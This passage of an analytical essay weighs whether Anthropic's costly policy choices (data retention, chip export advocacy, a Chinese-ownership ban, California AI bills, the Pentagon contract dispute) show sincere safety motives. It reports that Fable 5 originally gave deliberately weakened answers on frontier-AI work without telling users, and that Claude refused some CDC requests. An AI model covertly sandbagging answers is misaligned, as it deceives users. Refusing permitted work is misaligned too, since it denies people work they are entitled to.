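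The loss was probably moderate, because a company that refused Fable 5 could still use Claude's older models. Suppose customers with zero-retention contracts brought in a fifth of the revenue from newer models, and half of them refused. At the third-quarter rate, those who refused would have accounted for about $1.4bn a quarter. If Anthropic lost 10% to 25% of that by not selling them the better model, the rule cost $0.14bn to $0.34bn for each full quarter the model was on sale. If they all moved their spending to a rival, the rule cost the full $1.4bn, or 8% of revenue. Mowshowitz does not say how much of the third-quarter slowdown he blames on the rule.

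The benefit to Anthropic is disputed. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) argues that records of real work are among the most valuable data for improving a model, and predicts that the company will eventually train on them if customers tolerate the rule. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never will. It could have made that promise more credible from the start by letting someone else hold the data.

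It did so after less than three months. OpenAI had meanwhile offered customers an alternative. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system that would look for patterns of misuse across related requests and send OpenAI only a narrow warning, without OpenAI keeping the data. The following month, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a replacement that stores the records in the customer's own cloud account. Automated systems still examine the records, but any warning goes to the customer's staff for review. The service is free. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers by November 23.

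The replacement weakens the theory that Anthropic mainly wanted the data, because a lab with that aim would have had little reason to build a system that keeps the data out of its hands. However, a commercial lab that had misjudged its customers would also have dropped the requirement, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) describes the change as a response to pressure from businesses.

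The interim arrangement is harder to explain as a safety decision. Anthropic restored zero data retention for eligible customers until the new system was ready, although it had just explained that catching serious misuse required stored data. Large, well-known companies are unlikely to plan cyberattacks, but Anthropic had reported that attackers were stealing business customers' credentials, so someone else could misuse these companies' accounts. For some months, Anthropic accepted a gap in its monitoring to keep those customers.

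OpenAI kept zero retention for business customers throughout the summer, which suggests that a commercial lab would probably not have imposed the June rule. If a sincere lab would have imposed it with probability 0.5 and a commercial one with probability 0.25, the likelihood ratio is 2, and an observer who started at even odds would put the probability of sincerity at 67%. If a sincere lab would then have retreated with probability 0.7 and a commercial one with probability 0.9, the retreat lowers the ratio to about 1.6 and the observer's estimate to 61%.

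### Limits on building rival models

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on helping people build frontier language models, including work such as designing AI chips or the systems that train very large models. Originally, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer to such a request without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in one part of a 319-page system card. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

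The policy drew fierce criticism, including from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Dean Ball, who called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that labs use safety as cover for monopoly. Within about two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. Requests that trigger them now go to Opus 4.8, as those about cybersecurity do. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped the restriction altogether.

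Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers whose models posed similar risks without similar safeguards. The restriction cost it almost nothing in sales. If revenue fell in proportion to traffic, the loss would be about $5m, or 0.03% of the third quarter's $17.0bn. The restriction also made the company's best product less useful to its competitors, and its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic therefore probably gained overall, and a lab with no interest in safety would have wanted the same rule. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), saw both competitive and safety motives and considered the restriction legitimate on either ground.

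The secrecy doesn't help identify the motive either. Hidden limits are harder to evade, which would appeal to a lab worried about reckless developers and also to one worried about market share. The backlash hurt Anthropic's reputation, but the company seems not to have expected it on that scale, so the damage is weak evidence that it knowingly made a sacrifice.

Goldman also quotes a stronger objection from Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI. Anthropic was still using its top model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing and only the other developers would fall behind. Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 supports this. He thinks the business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A sincere lab could still defend the asymmetry if it believed its own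 safeguards were better than anyone else's. In Stratechery's view, Anthropic's leaders do believe this, and the belief is good for business remarkably often.

A rule that also restricted Anthropic's own research, or that exempted outside developers with equally strong safeguards, would have been much better evidence of sincerity. With either version, Anthropic would have given up some of the competitive advantage while still addressing the danger it described.

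## Support for chip export controls and AI laws

Anthropic has also asked the US government to hold other developers back, mainly by keeping advanced chips out of China. At the time, it relied partly on chips from Nvidia, which wanted to sell its chips in China. Anthropic has supported AI laws that most of its competitors opposed. A lab that takes such positions risks losing suppliers, investors and allies in government, but it may also end up with weaker rivals.

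### Chips for China

Since October 2022, US companies have needed a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The aim is to slow China's military and its AI labs, which need these chips in large numbers to train the strongest models. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls to the whole world with the Diffusion Rule, which set few limits for close allies, some for most other countries and strict ones for adversaries. The Trump administration cancelled that rule in May 2025, just before it was due to take effect, and later loosened the controls on China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents.

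Nvidia called the Diffusion Rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Maginative's *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls*. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, valued China's AI market at $50bn. He has also argued that shutting American suppliers out of China gives Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, a protected market. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* reports that H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, partly because China restricted purchases. Nvidia was therefore defending future sales in China more than current ones.

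### Anthropic's campaign and Nvidia's replies

In April 2025, Anthropic told the Commerce Department that the Diffusion Rule should be stricter. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) objected that buyers in most countries could get the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40m, without a licence. A smuggler could make repeated purchases just under that limit, so Anthropic wanted a lower one. It also asked for more enforcement funding and a way for countries with secure data centres to buy more chips under agreements between governments.

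The submission mentioned smugglers who had hidden processors in a fake pregnancy bump and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia told CNBC that American firms should innovate "rather than tell tall tales" about such smuggling, according to Maginative's *NVIDIA and Anthropic Clash Over AI Chip Export Controls*, which interpreted the remark as an accusation that Anthropic was using policy for competitive advantage. Anthropic repeated its position, telling Fortune that national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company".

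Smuggling does seem to have been a serious problem. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. They rely partly on a large gap between the servers Taiwan reports sending to China and those China reports receiving from Taiwan. (Two congressional committees are examining Nvidia's safeguards, but nobody has established that its chips were diverted.)

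Amodei's language became harsher when the government began allowing H200 sales to China. At Davos in January 2026, he called the policy "crazy" and said it was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). In July he again opposed selling China powerful chips or the machines for making them. In September he published an article urging further curbs. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), a Russian state media report, quotes Chinese commentators who called it "hostile" and "groundless".

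That month Anthropic also left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. ITI had asked Congress to remove three bills from the annual defence legislation. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) explains that the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review export licences for sensitive chips, the Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. ITI confirmed that Anthropic left because of the bills.

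### Did Nvidia punish Anthropic?

Anthropic's criticism did not stop Nvidia from doing business with it. In November 2025, seven months after the "tall tales" exchange, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10bn in Anthropic. In the same deal, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5bn, and Anthropic committed to buying $30bn of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which would run on Nvidia's chips.

No evidence has emerged that Nvidia charged Anthropic more or made it wait longer for chips. A mild penalty would be hard to see from outside, because Anthropic gets much of its Nvidia computing through cloud companies. But this also protects Anthropic, since Nvidia could not easily single it out without upsetting Microsoft or Amazon. Anthropic also uses chips designed by Amazon and Google, which gave Nvidia a reason to try to win its business. Much of this was foreseeable in April 2025, when Anthropic depended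 on Nvidia less than OpenAI did. Annoying Nvidia with the submission therefore carried fairly little risk.

The Davos speech was riskier because Nvidia had promised its money two months earlier and had not yet paid all of it. If Anthropic had lost the $10bn investment and sold Nvidia's shares to someone else at a price 2% lower, it would have lost about $200m. A 10% chance of that loss has an expected cost of $20m. If there was also a 5% chance that slower deliveries would cost Anthropic 5% of a year's revenue, that would add $47m, at the first-quarter rate of about $19bn a year. The total expected cost is then below $70m, or less than 0.4% of a year's revenue.

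These guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Still, Nvidia's investment makes it difficult to argue that Anthropic's position on chips cost it much money. But Anthropic kept criticising H200 sales after the investment gave it a reason to stop. A commercial lab would probably have dropped the subject, or at least left out the reference to North Korea.

By the autumn, Anthropic's position was also close to official policy. The White House had given technical assistance on the three bills, and in November the government issued tighter rules. Nvidia then stopped selling H200s to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang has since returned as chief executive, but Nanos and colleagues expect the tougher policy to last. A lab that supports chip controls now gains political allies in Washington, so its support is weaker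 evidence of sincerity than it was in January.

### The ban on Chinese-controlled customers

Anthropic gave up revenue in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies that are more than 50% Chinese-owned, wherever they operate. Its terms already excluded customers in China, but Chinese companies had kept access through foreign subsidiaries. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China either, but an expert quoted by the Daily Tribune (2025) called Anthropic's rule the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company.

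TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the ban could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars. An Anthropic executive had told the Financial Times that the figure was in the low hundreds of millions. By February 2026, Amodei described it as several hundred million. The earlier, smaller figure is better evidence of what Anthropic expected, though it also comes from the company.

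If "low hundreds of millions" means $100m to $300m a year, the ban cost 1.4% to 4.3% of revenue at the $7bn annual rate that Amodei gave in October 2025. That is slightly more than the cost of withholding Mythos Preview, and the ban has no end date. If sales to these companies had grown as fast as the rest of Anthropic's business, they would have brought in $240m to $730m in the third quarter of 2026. The loss is smaller if Anthropic was short of computing capacity and sold the capacity freed by the ban to other customers.

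Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gave two reasons for the ban. The first was that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, so Claude could end up serving the Chinese military. The second was that Chinese-owned customers could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) and then compete with American companies. Anthropic therefore named a private benefit as well as a security reason.

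A narrower rule could have achieved most of that benefit. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it could have excluded Chinese AI developers while still selling to Chinese-owned carmakers and game studios. The ban also did little to stop labs determined to copy Claude, because a ban based on ownership mainly removes customers who are honest about who owns them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

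Anthropic may also have hoped that the ban would impress officials in Washington. But OpenAI and Google had the same reason to want the officials' goodwill, and neither had announced such a rule. If a sincere lab would have imposed the ban with probability 0.5 and a commercial lab with probability 0.25, the likelihood ratio is 2, and an observer who started at even odds would be 67% confident that the lab is sincere. The ban is stronger evidence that Anthropic's leaders fear powerful AI in the hands of the Chinese state than that they are careful with their own models.

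### Weaker rivals

Chip controls slow down Chinese labs, which addresses the danger Amodei says he wants to avert and also gives Anthropic a commercial advantage. He told a Davos audience that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). If so, Anthropic had little to gain immediately from weaker Chinese labs. But he had an obvious reason to say this, and a commercial lab would also think about competitors it might face later. By July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a lower price.

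Because the two motives recommend the same policy on chips, the more useful evidence comes from the parts of Anthropic's programme where they diverge.

| Position | Gain for Anthropic | Cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips and chipmaking tools from China | Weaker Chinese rivals | Friction with Nvidia |
| Tighter limits on sales to third countries | Less smuggling to those rivals | Possibly fewer places abroad to rent computing |
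| Export controls on model weights, part of the Diffusion Rule | Very little | Limits on where it can keep its own models |
| No sales to Chinese-owned companies | Somewhat less distillation | $0.1bn to $0.3bn a year at 2025 prices |
| No ban on Chinese open-weight models | None | More low-priced competition at home |
| Safety tests for all highly capable models | A burden on rivals too | Possible delays to its own launches |

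The rule's controls on model weights applied to closed models like Claude but exempted openly published ones, so they restricted Anthropic but not some of its competitors. This was probably not a large burden, since Anthropic already wanted to keep its weights in secure places. The limits on third countries may not have burdened it much either. The government's November 2026 rule requires new licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States.

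Open-weight models are the best test in the table. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering whether to ban American businesses from using Chinese ones. This would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors from its most important market. Amodei rejected a ban in Anthropic's statement on open weights. He acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition, but said it would not stop the Chinese military from using a model it had trained in secret, or criminals from misusing a public one. OpenAI took a more protectionist position in March 2025, suggesting that allied countries prohibit Chinese models that posed privacy and security risks.

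Amodei was answering critics, so his statement is weaker evidence. Many technology companies had signed a letter in favour of open weights, and publicly calling for a ban would have confirmed the suspicions about Anthropic. A commercial lab might have opposed a ban just to end the argument, but it would more likely have signed the letter as well, as Google and OpenAI did after some hesitation, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic gave up the goodwill and the protection from criticism that signing would have brought. It refused because it disagreed with the letter's claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers.

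### SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100m to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, and could have been liable if their models caused mass casualties or at least $500m of damage. Anthropic's position on the bill was mixed, though Lansing writes that the company publicly opposed it. In July 2024, Anthropic offered support if legislators made certain changes. It wanted the state to penalise developers for actual disasters, have less power to intervene beforehand, and drop a proposed new regulator. Legislators made several of these changes. In August, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill even after the changes, and Newsom vetoed it.

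The changes Anthropic asked for lowered its own legal risk, so a lab with commercial motives would have asked for them too. Such a lab would have had less reason to send the August letter, which helped a bill that still created new liabilities for Anthropic. But a lab that was sure the bill would save lives would have endorsed it outright. The episode fits both a sincere lab that disliked the drafting and a commercial one that wanted the mildest bill it could get while still looking responsible.

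Anthropic endorsed the next attempt, SB 53, in September 2025, before it passed. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI and Google did not endorse the bill. OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had signed up to comparable European or federal arrangements, and trade groups that Google supported argued against the bill.

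SB 53 required little change from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework and reports on its models. The maximum penalty is $1m per violation, less than Anthropic's average revenue for two hours in 2025. The law also stops competitors from saving money by publishing less, so a commercial lab in Anthropic's position could easily have supported it. The main downside was political, because the White House wanted fewer state AI laws. If a sincere lab would have endorsed SB 53 with probability 0.9 and a commercial one with probability 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 in favor of sincerity.

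Anthropic has since asked for stronger measures. Lansing cites a Politico report from October 2026 that the company had been quietly promoting its own federal bill in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. This lobbying brought Anthropic little publicity, so it is harder to dismiss as image-building. Lansing suspects instead that Anthropic wants to keep control of how the government regulates it. The threshold is also so high that the power might never affect a model Anthropic wanted to sell.

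Rules on using AI to speed up AI development would cost Anthropic much more. According to the S-1 passages Lansing quotes, the company has advocated industry-wide standards for such use, so that capabilities do not advance faster than safety practices. If its business depends on these methods as heavily as Mowshowitz believes, a strict standard would restrict what it needs most. But Anthropic gives up little by asking for a standard until a government is close to adopting one, and this one would restrict its rivals as well.

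### Political money and the charge of regulatory capture

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20m to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and chip controls. Leading the Future, a rival political fund, had raised $125m to oppose strict AI regulation. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Anthropic's donation equalled about nine hours of its revenue that quarter. The risk of making political enemies matters more than the money, because Anthropic may have to deal with winning candidates whose opponents it funded.

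David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. He said the company was using fear to encourage state laws that hurt start-ups. Amodei replied publicly that managing AI's effects should be a matter of "policy over politics", and noted that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had grown from $1bn to $7bn in nine months. That growth suggests Anthropic's politics had not driven many customers away, so it is better evidence that the business was doing well than that the company was making a sacrifice.

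Sacks's charge doesn't fit SB 53 very well. A large company that wants to use regulation against start-ups needs rules that impose high fixed costs on everyone, but SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500m in annual revenue, which leaves out almost every start-up. The charge is more plausible for rules that affect open-weight developers, because safety testing before release is harder on a company that cannot monitor or withdraw its model afterwards. Quartz reports that Sacks returned to this theme in July 2026, after leaving his post, and suggested that Anthropic was using safety concerns to shield its closed models. Amodei wants the tests to apply to open and closed models alike and supports exempting less capable models built by start-ups and universities, though closed labs would probably still find the tests easier to pass.

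A lab can also benefit from a rule it supports for honest reasons. To decide between Sacks's account and Amodei's, an observer would need to see Anthropic support a rule that hurt it more than its rivals. Among its positions on chips, its support for controls on model weights comes closest, but the burden was light. Nearly all the AI legislation it has supported would bind OpenAI and Google equally.

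### The backlash in the prospectus

Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that its positions on AI regulation and safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) points out that companies routinely warn about changes in policy. But part of Anthropic's warning describes what has already happened. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its positions "have attracted" criticism from influential political figures. Anthropic thought it might also face investigations, selectively applied rules, and worse treatment over government contracts or visas for its staff. It still expects to continue its advocacy, although a company that cared only about its share price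 would have had reason to promise a quieter approach.

It is hard to tell how much of the hostility came from this advocacy. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, and in June the government used export controls against Anthropic's own models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic also kept some of its access. President Trump mocked Amodei online in September 2026 but had a private dinner with him the same month, as Lansing notes.

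### Losing allies and losing revenue

As a company grows, it can absorb a lost sale more easily, but a hostile government can do it more harm because a blocked release or refused contract affects a larger business. A lab can also usually decide how much revenue to give up and when to stop, but it can't decide how an offended ally will respond. An executive who only wanted a good reputation would prefer a loss with a known limit, such as forgone revenue.

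Allies can also be easier to win back than customers, if they need the lab. Nvidia needed Anthropic as a buyer, so it hardly behaved like a lost ally. Anthropic's loss from leaving ITI was real but modest, and was mostly a loss of influence over other legislation. Losing allies is also weak evidence of sincerity when a lab has others to turn to. Leaving ITI brought Anthropic closer to the groups that wanted the chip bills to pass, including conservative organisations such as Heritage Action and members of both parties in Congress.

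Anthropic's positions as a whole are harder to explain that way. Its stance on chips pleased China hawks, but it declined to support the ban on Chinese open-weight models that some officials were considering. It angered the White House over state laws and much of the industry over chips and open weights. A commercial lab looking for political protection could have supported chip controls and stayed quiet about regulation, which would have satisfied the hawks without provoking Sacks. These positions all come from Anthropic's views about AI and China, so an observer who has already counted the customer ban should not treat each one as new evidence. If, given the ban, a sincere lab is 1.3 times as likely as an insincere one to take this combination of positions, the observer's confidence that Anthropic is sincere rises from 67% to 72%.

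## Refused military and surveillance uses

Anthropic's most damaging dispute with the US government was over a contract. In February 2026, the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Officials had told it two days earlier how they would punish a refusal, so this is a rare case of a lab knowing the threatened penalty before it decided. The lawsuits that followed made public much of what the two sides wrote at the time.

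### The contract and the two exceptions

Anthropic had been an eager military supplier. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200m.

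Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts.

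In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defended the weapons exception mainly on safety grounds and the surveillance exception mainly on civil liberties grounds. He argued that today's models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, though he accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract for all lawful uses would have allowed that.

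Amodei also wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, neither exception had hindered the military's use of Claude. If so, the company sacrificed almost nothing for the two limits until the Pentagon insisted on removing them.

### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence contracts. It would also stop Anthropic from working with any other agency or anyone affiliated with the department. Alternatively, Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised them.

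Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He pointed out that one threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security and another that it was essential, and he offered to help the military switch suppliers.

The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that already relied on it, including the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and forbade any company that does business with the military from having "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic repeated that it supported all lawful national-security uses apart from the two exceptions.

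The formal designation of March 3 was narrower than Hegseth's post and covered only work on the Pentagon's own systems. On March 4, Emil Michael, the official whose memo had justified the designation, emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here," but they never reached an agreement.

### The Pentagon's case

Military commanders need to know that their software will work whenever the law allows them to use it. In the Pentagon's view, a supplier with its own list of forbidden uses might leave them with a model that refuses a task in the middle of an operation. Michael also argued that Anthropic could alter Claude's behaviour to suit its own views. He was alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. (Press reports identified this as the capture of Venezuela's president in January.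 Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.)

Anthropic had good answers to some of these concerns. It cannot change or switch off a model once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Government lawyers replied that AI models are too large and opaque to inspect like a piece of hardware. The worry about refusals also had some basis. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem.

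These arguments are a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to forbid a uniform maker from using Claude for its payroll. Even if the Pentagon is right about the operational danger, that is little evidence about Anthropic's motives, since a lab can sincerely hold a position that makes soldiers less safe.

### Two laws, two courts

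Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The law in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was such an adversary. She also found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it in public. Her ruling blocked Trump's ban on federal use and Hegseth's order to contractors, as well as the designation.

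The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference in the military's AI supply during a conflict.

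On September 25, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law behind the designation covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law did not require a bad motive. It wrote that it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but this is hardly evidence of sincerity, because the court was setting motive aside. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

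On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force for now.

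The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted against Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, in which case a quiet refusal would have led to the same losses. Lin thought the public criticism had brought on the punishment, because the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. If she is right, Anthropic might have lost only its Pentagon business by refusing quietly. Its other losses came from speaking out, which also earned it most of the public sympathy it received.

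### What Anthropic could expect to lose

When Amodei refused, he could be fairly sure of losing the Pentagon's business. The existing agreement was worth at most $100m a year. Anthropic's head of public-sector sales later put revenue from existing and expected defence contracts at more than $150m a year, about 1.1% of the company's annualised revenue of $14bn at the time.

The wider threats were less certain but potentially much more expensive. The table uses figures that Anthropic's executives gave in March, with "multiple billions" taken as $3bn. The probabilities are guesses at how likely each outcome looked on February 26.

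| Possible loss | Revenue per year | Assumed probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts | $150m | 100% | $150m |
| Other public-sector sales | $350m | 50% | $175m |
| Contractors and other companies, if a broad ban lasted | $3bn | 10% | $300m |
| **Total** | | | **$625m** |

The total expected loss is about 4.5% of a year's revenue at the February rate, or $275m in gross profit at a 44% margin. It would be about 3% of revenue if the chance of a lasting broad ban was 3%, and nearly 9% if the chance was 30%. The middle estimate of 4.5% is slightly above the top of the range for the ban on Chinese-owned customers.

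The table also leaves out the worst case, in which Anthropic lost the machines that run Claude. Anthropic relies for computing on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell to the Pentagon, so this could have happened if Hegseth had enforced his order literally. Investors had valued the company at $380bn earlier in February, so even a 1% chance of ruin would have meant an expected loss of $3.8bn. Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to think the law did not let Hegseth enforce the order that way, and the cloud companies would probably have fought him. But Anthropic could not be certain of either on February 26, and a purely commercial lab would have taken that risk very seriously.

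### What its executives swore in March

Anthropic filed its lawsuits on March 9. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, published extracts from three executives' sworn declarations, which contain the main figures.

| Item | Amount | What the executives said |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Over $150m a year | They expected to lose this immediately |
| All public-sector revenue expected in 2026 | Over $500m a year | It could shrink substantially or disappear |
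| Future sales through a partner working for the Food and Drug Administration | Over $100m | The partner had switched to a rival model |
| Negotiations with financial institutions | About $180m | The dispute had disrupted them |
| One customer's contract | $15m | The customer had paused it |
| One financial technology customer's contract | $10m | The customer had cut it to $5m |
| Company revenue in 2026 | "Multiple billions" | The government's actions could reduce it by this much |

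The only definite losses were the partner's switch and the $5m cut, and even the partner's $100m was revenue Anthropic had hoped to earn later. With the paused contract and the disrupted negotiations, the total is about $300m if none of the items overlap. More than 100 business customers had also contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of being associated with it.

A plaintiff asking for an emergency order has to show serious harm that money could not easily repair later, so Anthropic had a strong reason to give high estimates of its losses. The executives could face penalties for lying under oath, but words such as "could" let them describe large losses without claiming they would happen. Anthropic had given its customers a more reassuring account four days earlier, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left the "vast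 majority" of them unaffected. Both accounts can be true, because the designation was legally narrow but frightened many companies outside its scope.

### What happened to its revenue

Anthropic lost most of its Pentagon business. By mid-June, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). In *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, Curi (2026) reported that the administration was divided in September, but the Pentagon was standing by its blacklisting of Anthropic.

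Lin cites news reports that two other agencies, the National Security Agency and NASA, were deploying Mythos Preview around April, only weeks after the ban. Lin also suspended the broad measures after less than a month, so customers never faced the full ban that the executives had described.

Deccan Chronicle reports from the prospectus that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, though that figure may leave out sales through contractors. One per cent of the 2025 total is about $46m, so most of the $500m was business that Anthropic had not yet won. That growth might have been considerable, because the company's annualised public-sector revenue had quadrupled between December and January.

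Anthropic has described its total losses differently to different audiences. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported in September that the company said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A week later, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quoted Anthropic's prospectus, which said only that the company "may experience material revenue losses". The cautious wording is partly legal habit, but the milder statement carries more weight because Anthropic is legally liable for the prospectus.

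Meanwhile, the company grew faster than ever, with its annual revenue rate rising from $9bn at the end of 2025 to over $30bn by early April 2026. Anthropic's finance chief swore in March that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence, but a later funding round valued the company at $965bn, according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for Proposed IPO*. That was about two and a half times the February valuation.

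Consumers responded to the refusal at once. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States on February 28, overtaking ChatGPT. Anthropic said that daily sign-ups had set a new record every day that week and that paid subscriptions had more than doubled since the start of the year. But the app had already climbed from outside the top 100 at the end of January into the top 20 for most of February, helped by a Super Bowl advertisement, so it is unclear how much of this growth the refusal caused.

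The timing of the revenue growth also limits how much the refusal can explain. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $14bn by mid-February and about $19bn by the first days of March, so nearly half of the rise from $9bn to $30bn came before consumers had much time to react to the ban.

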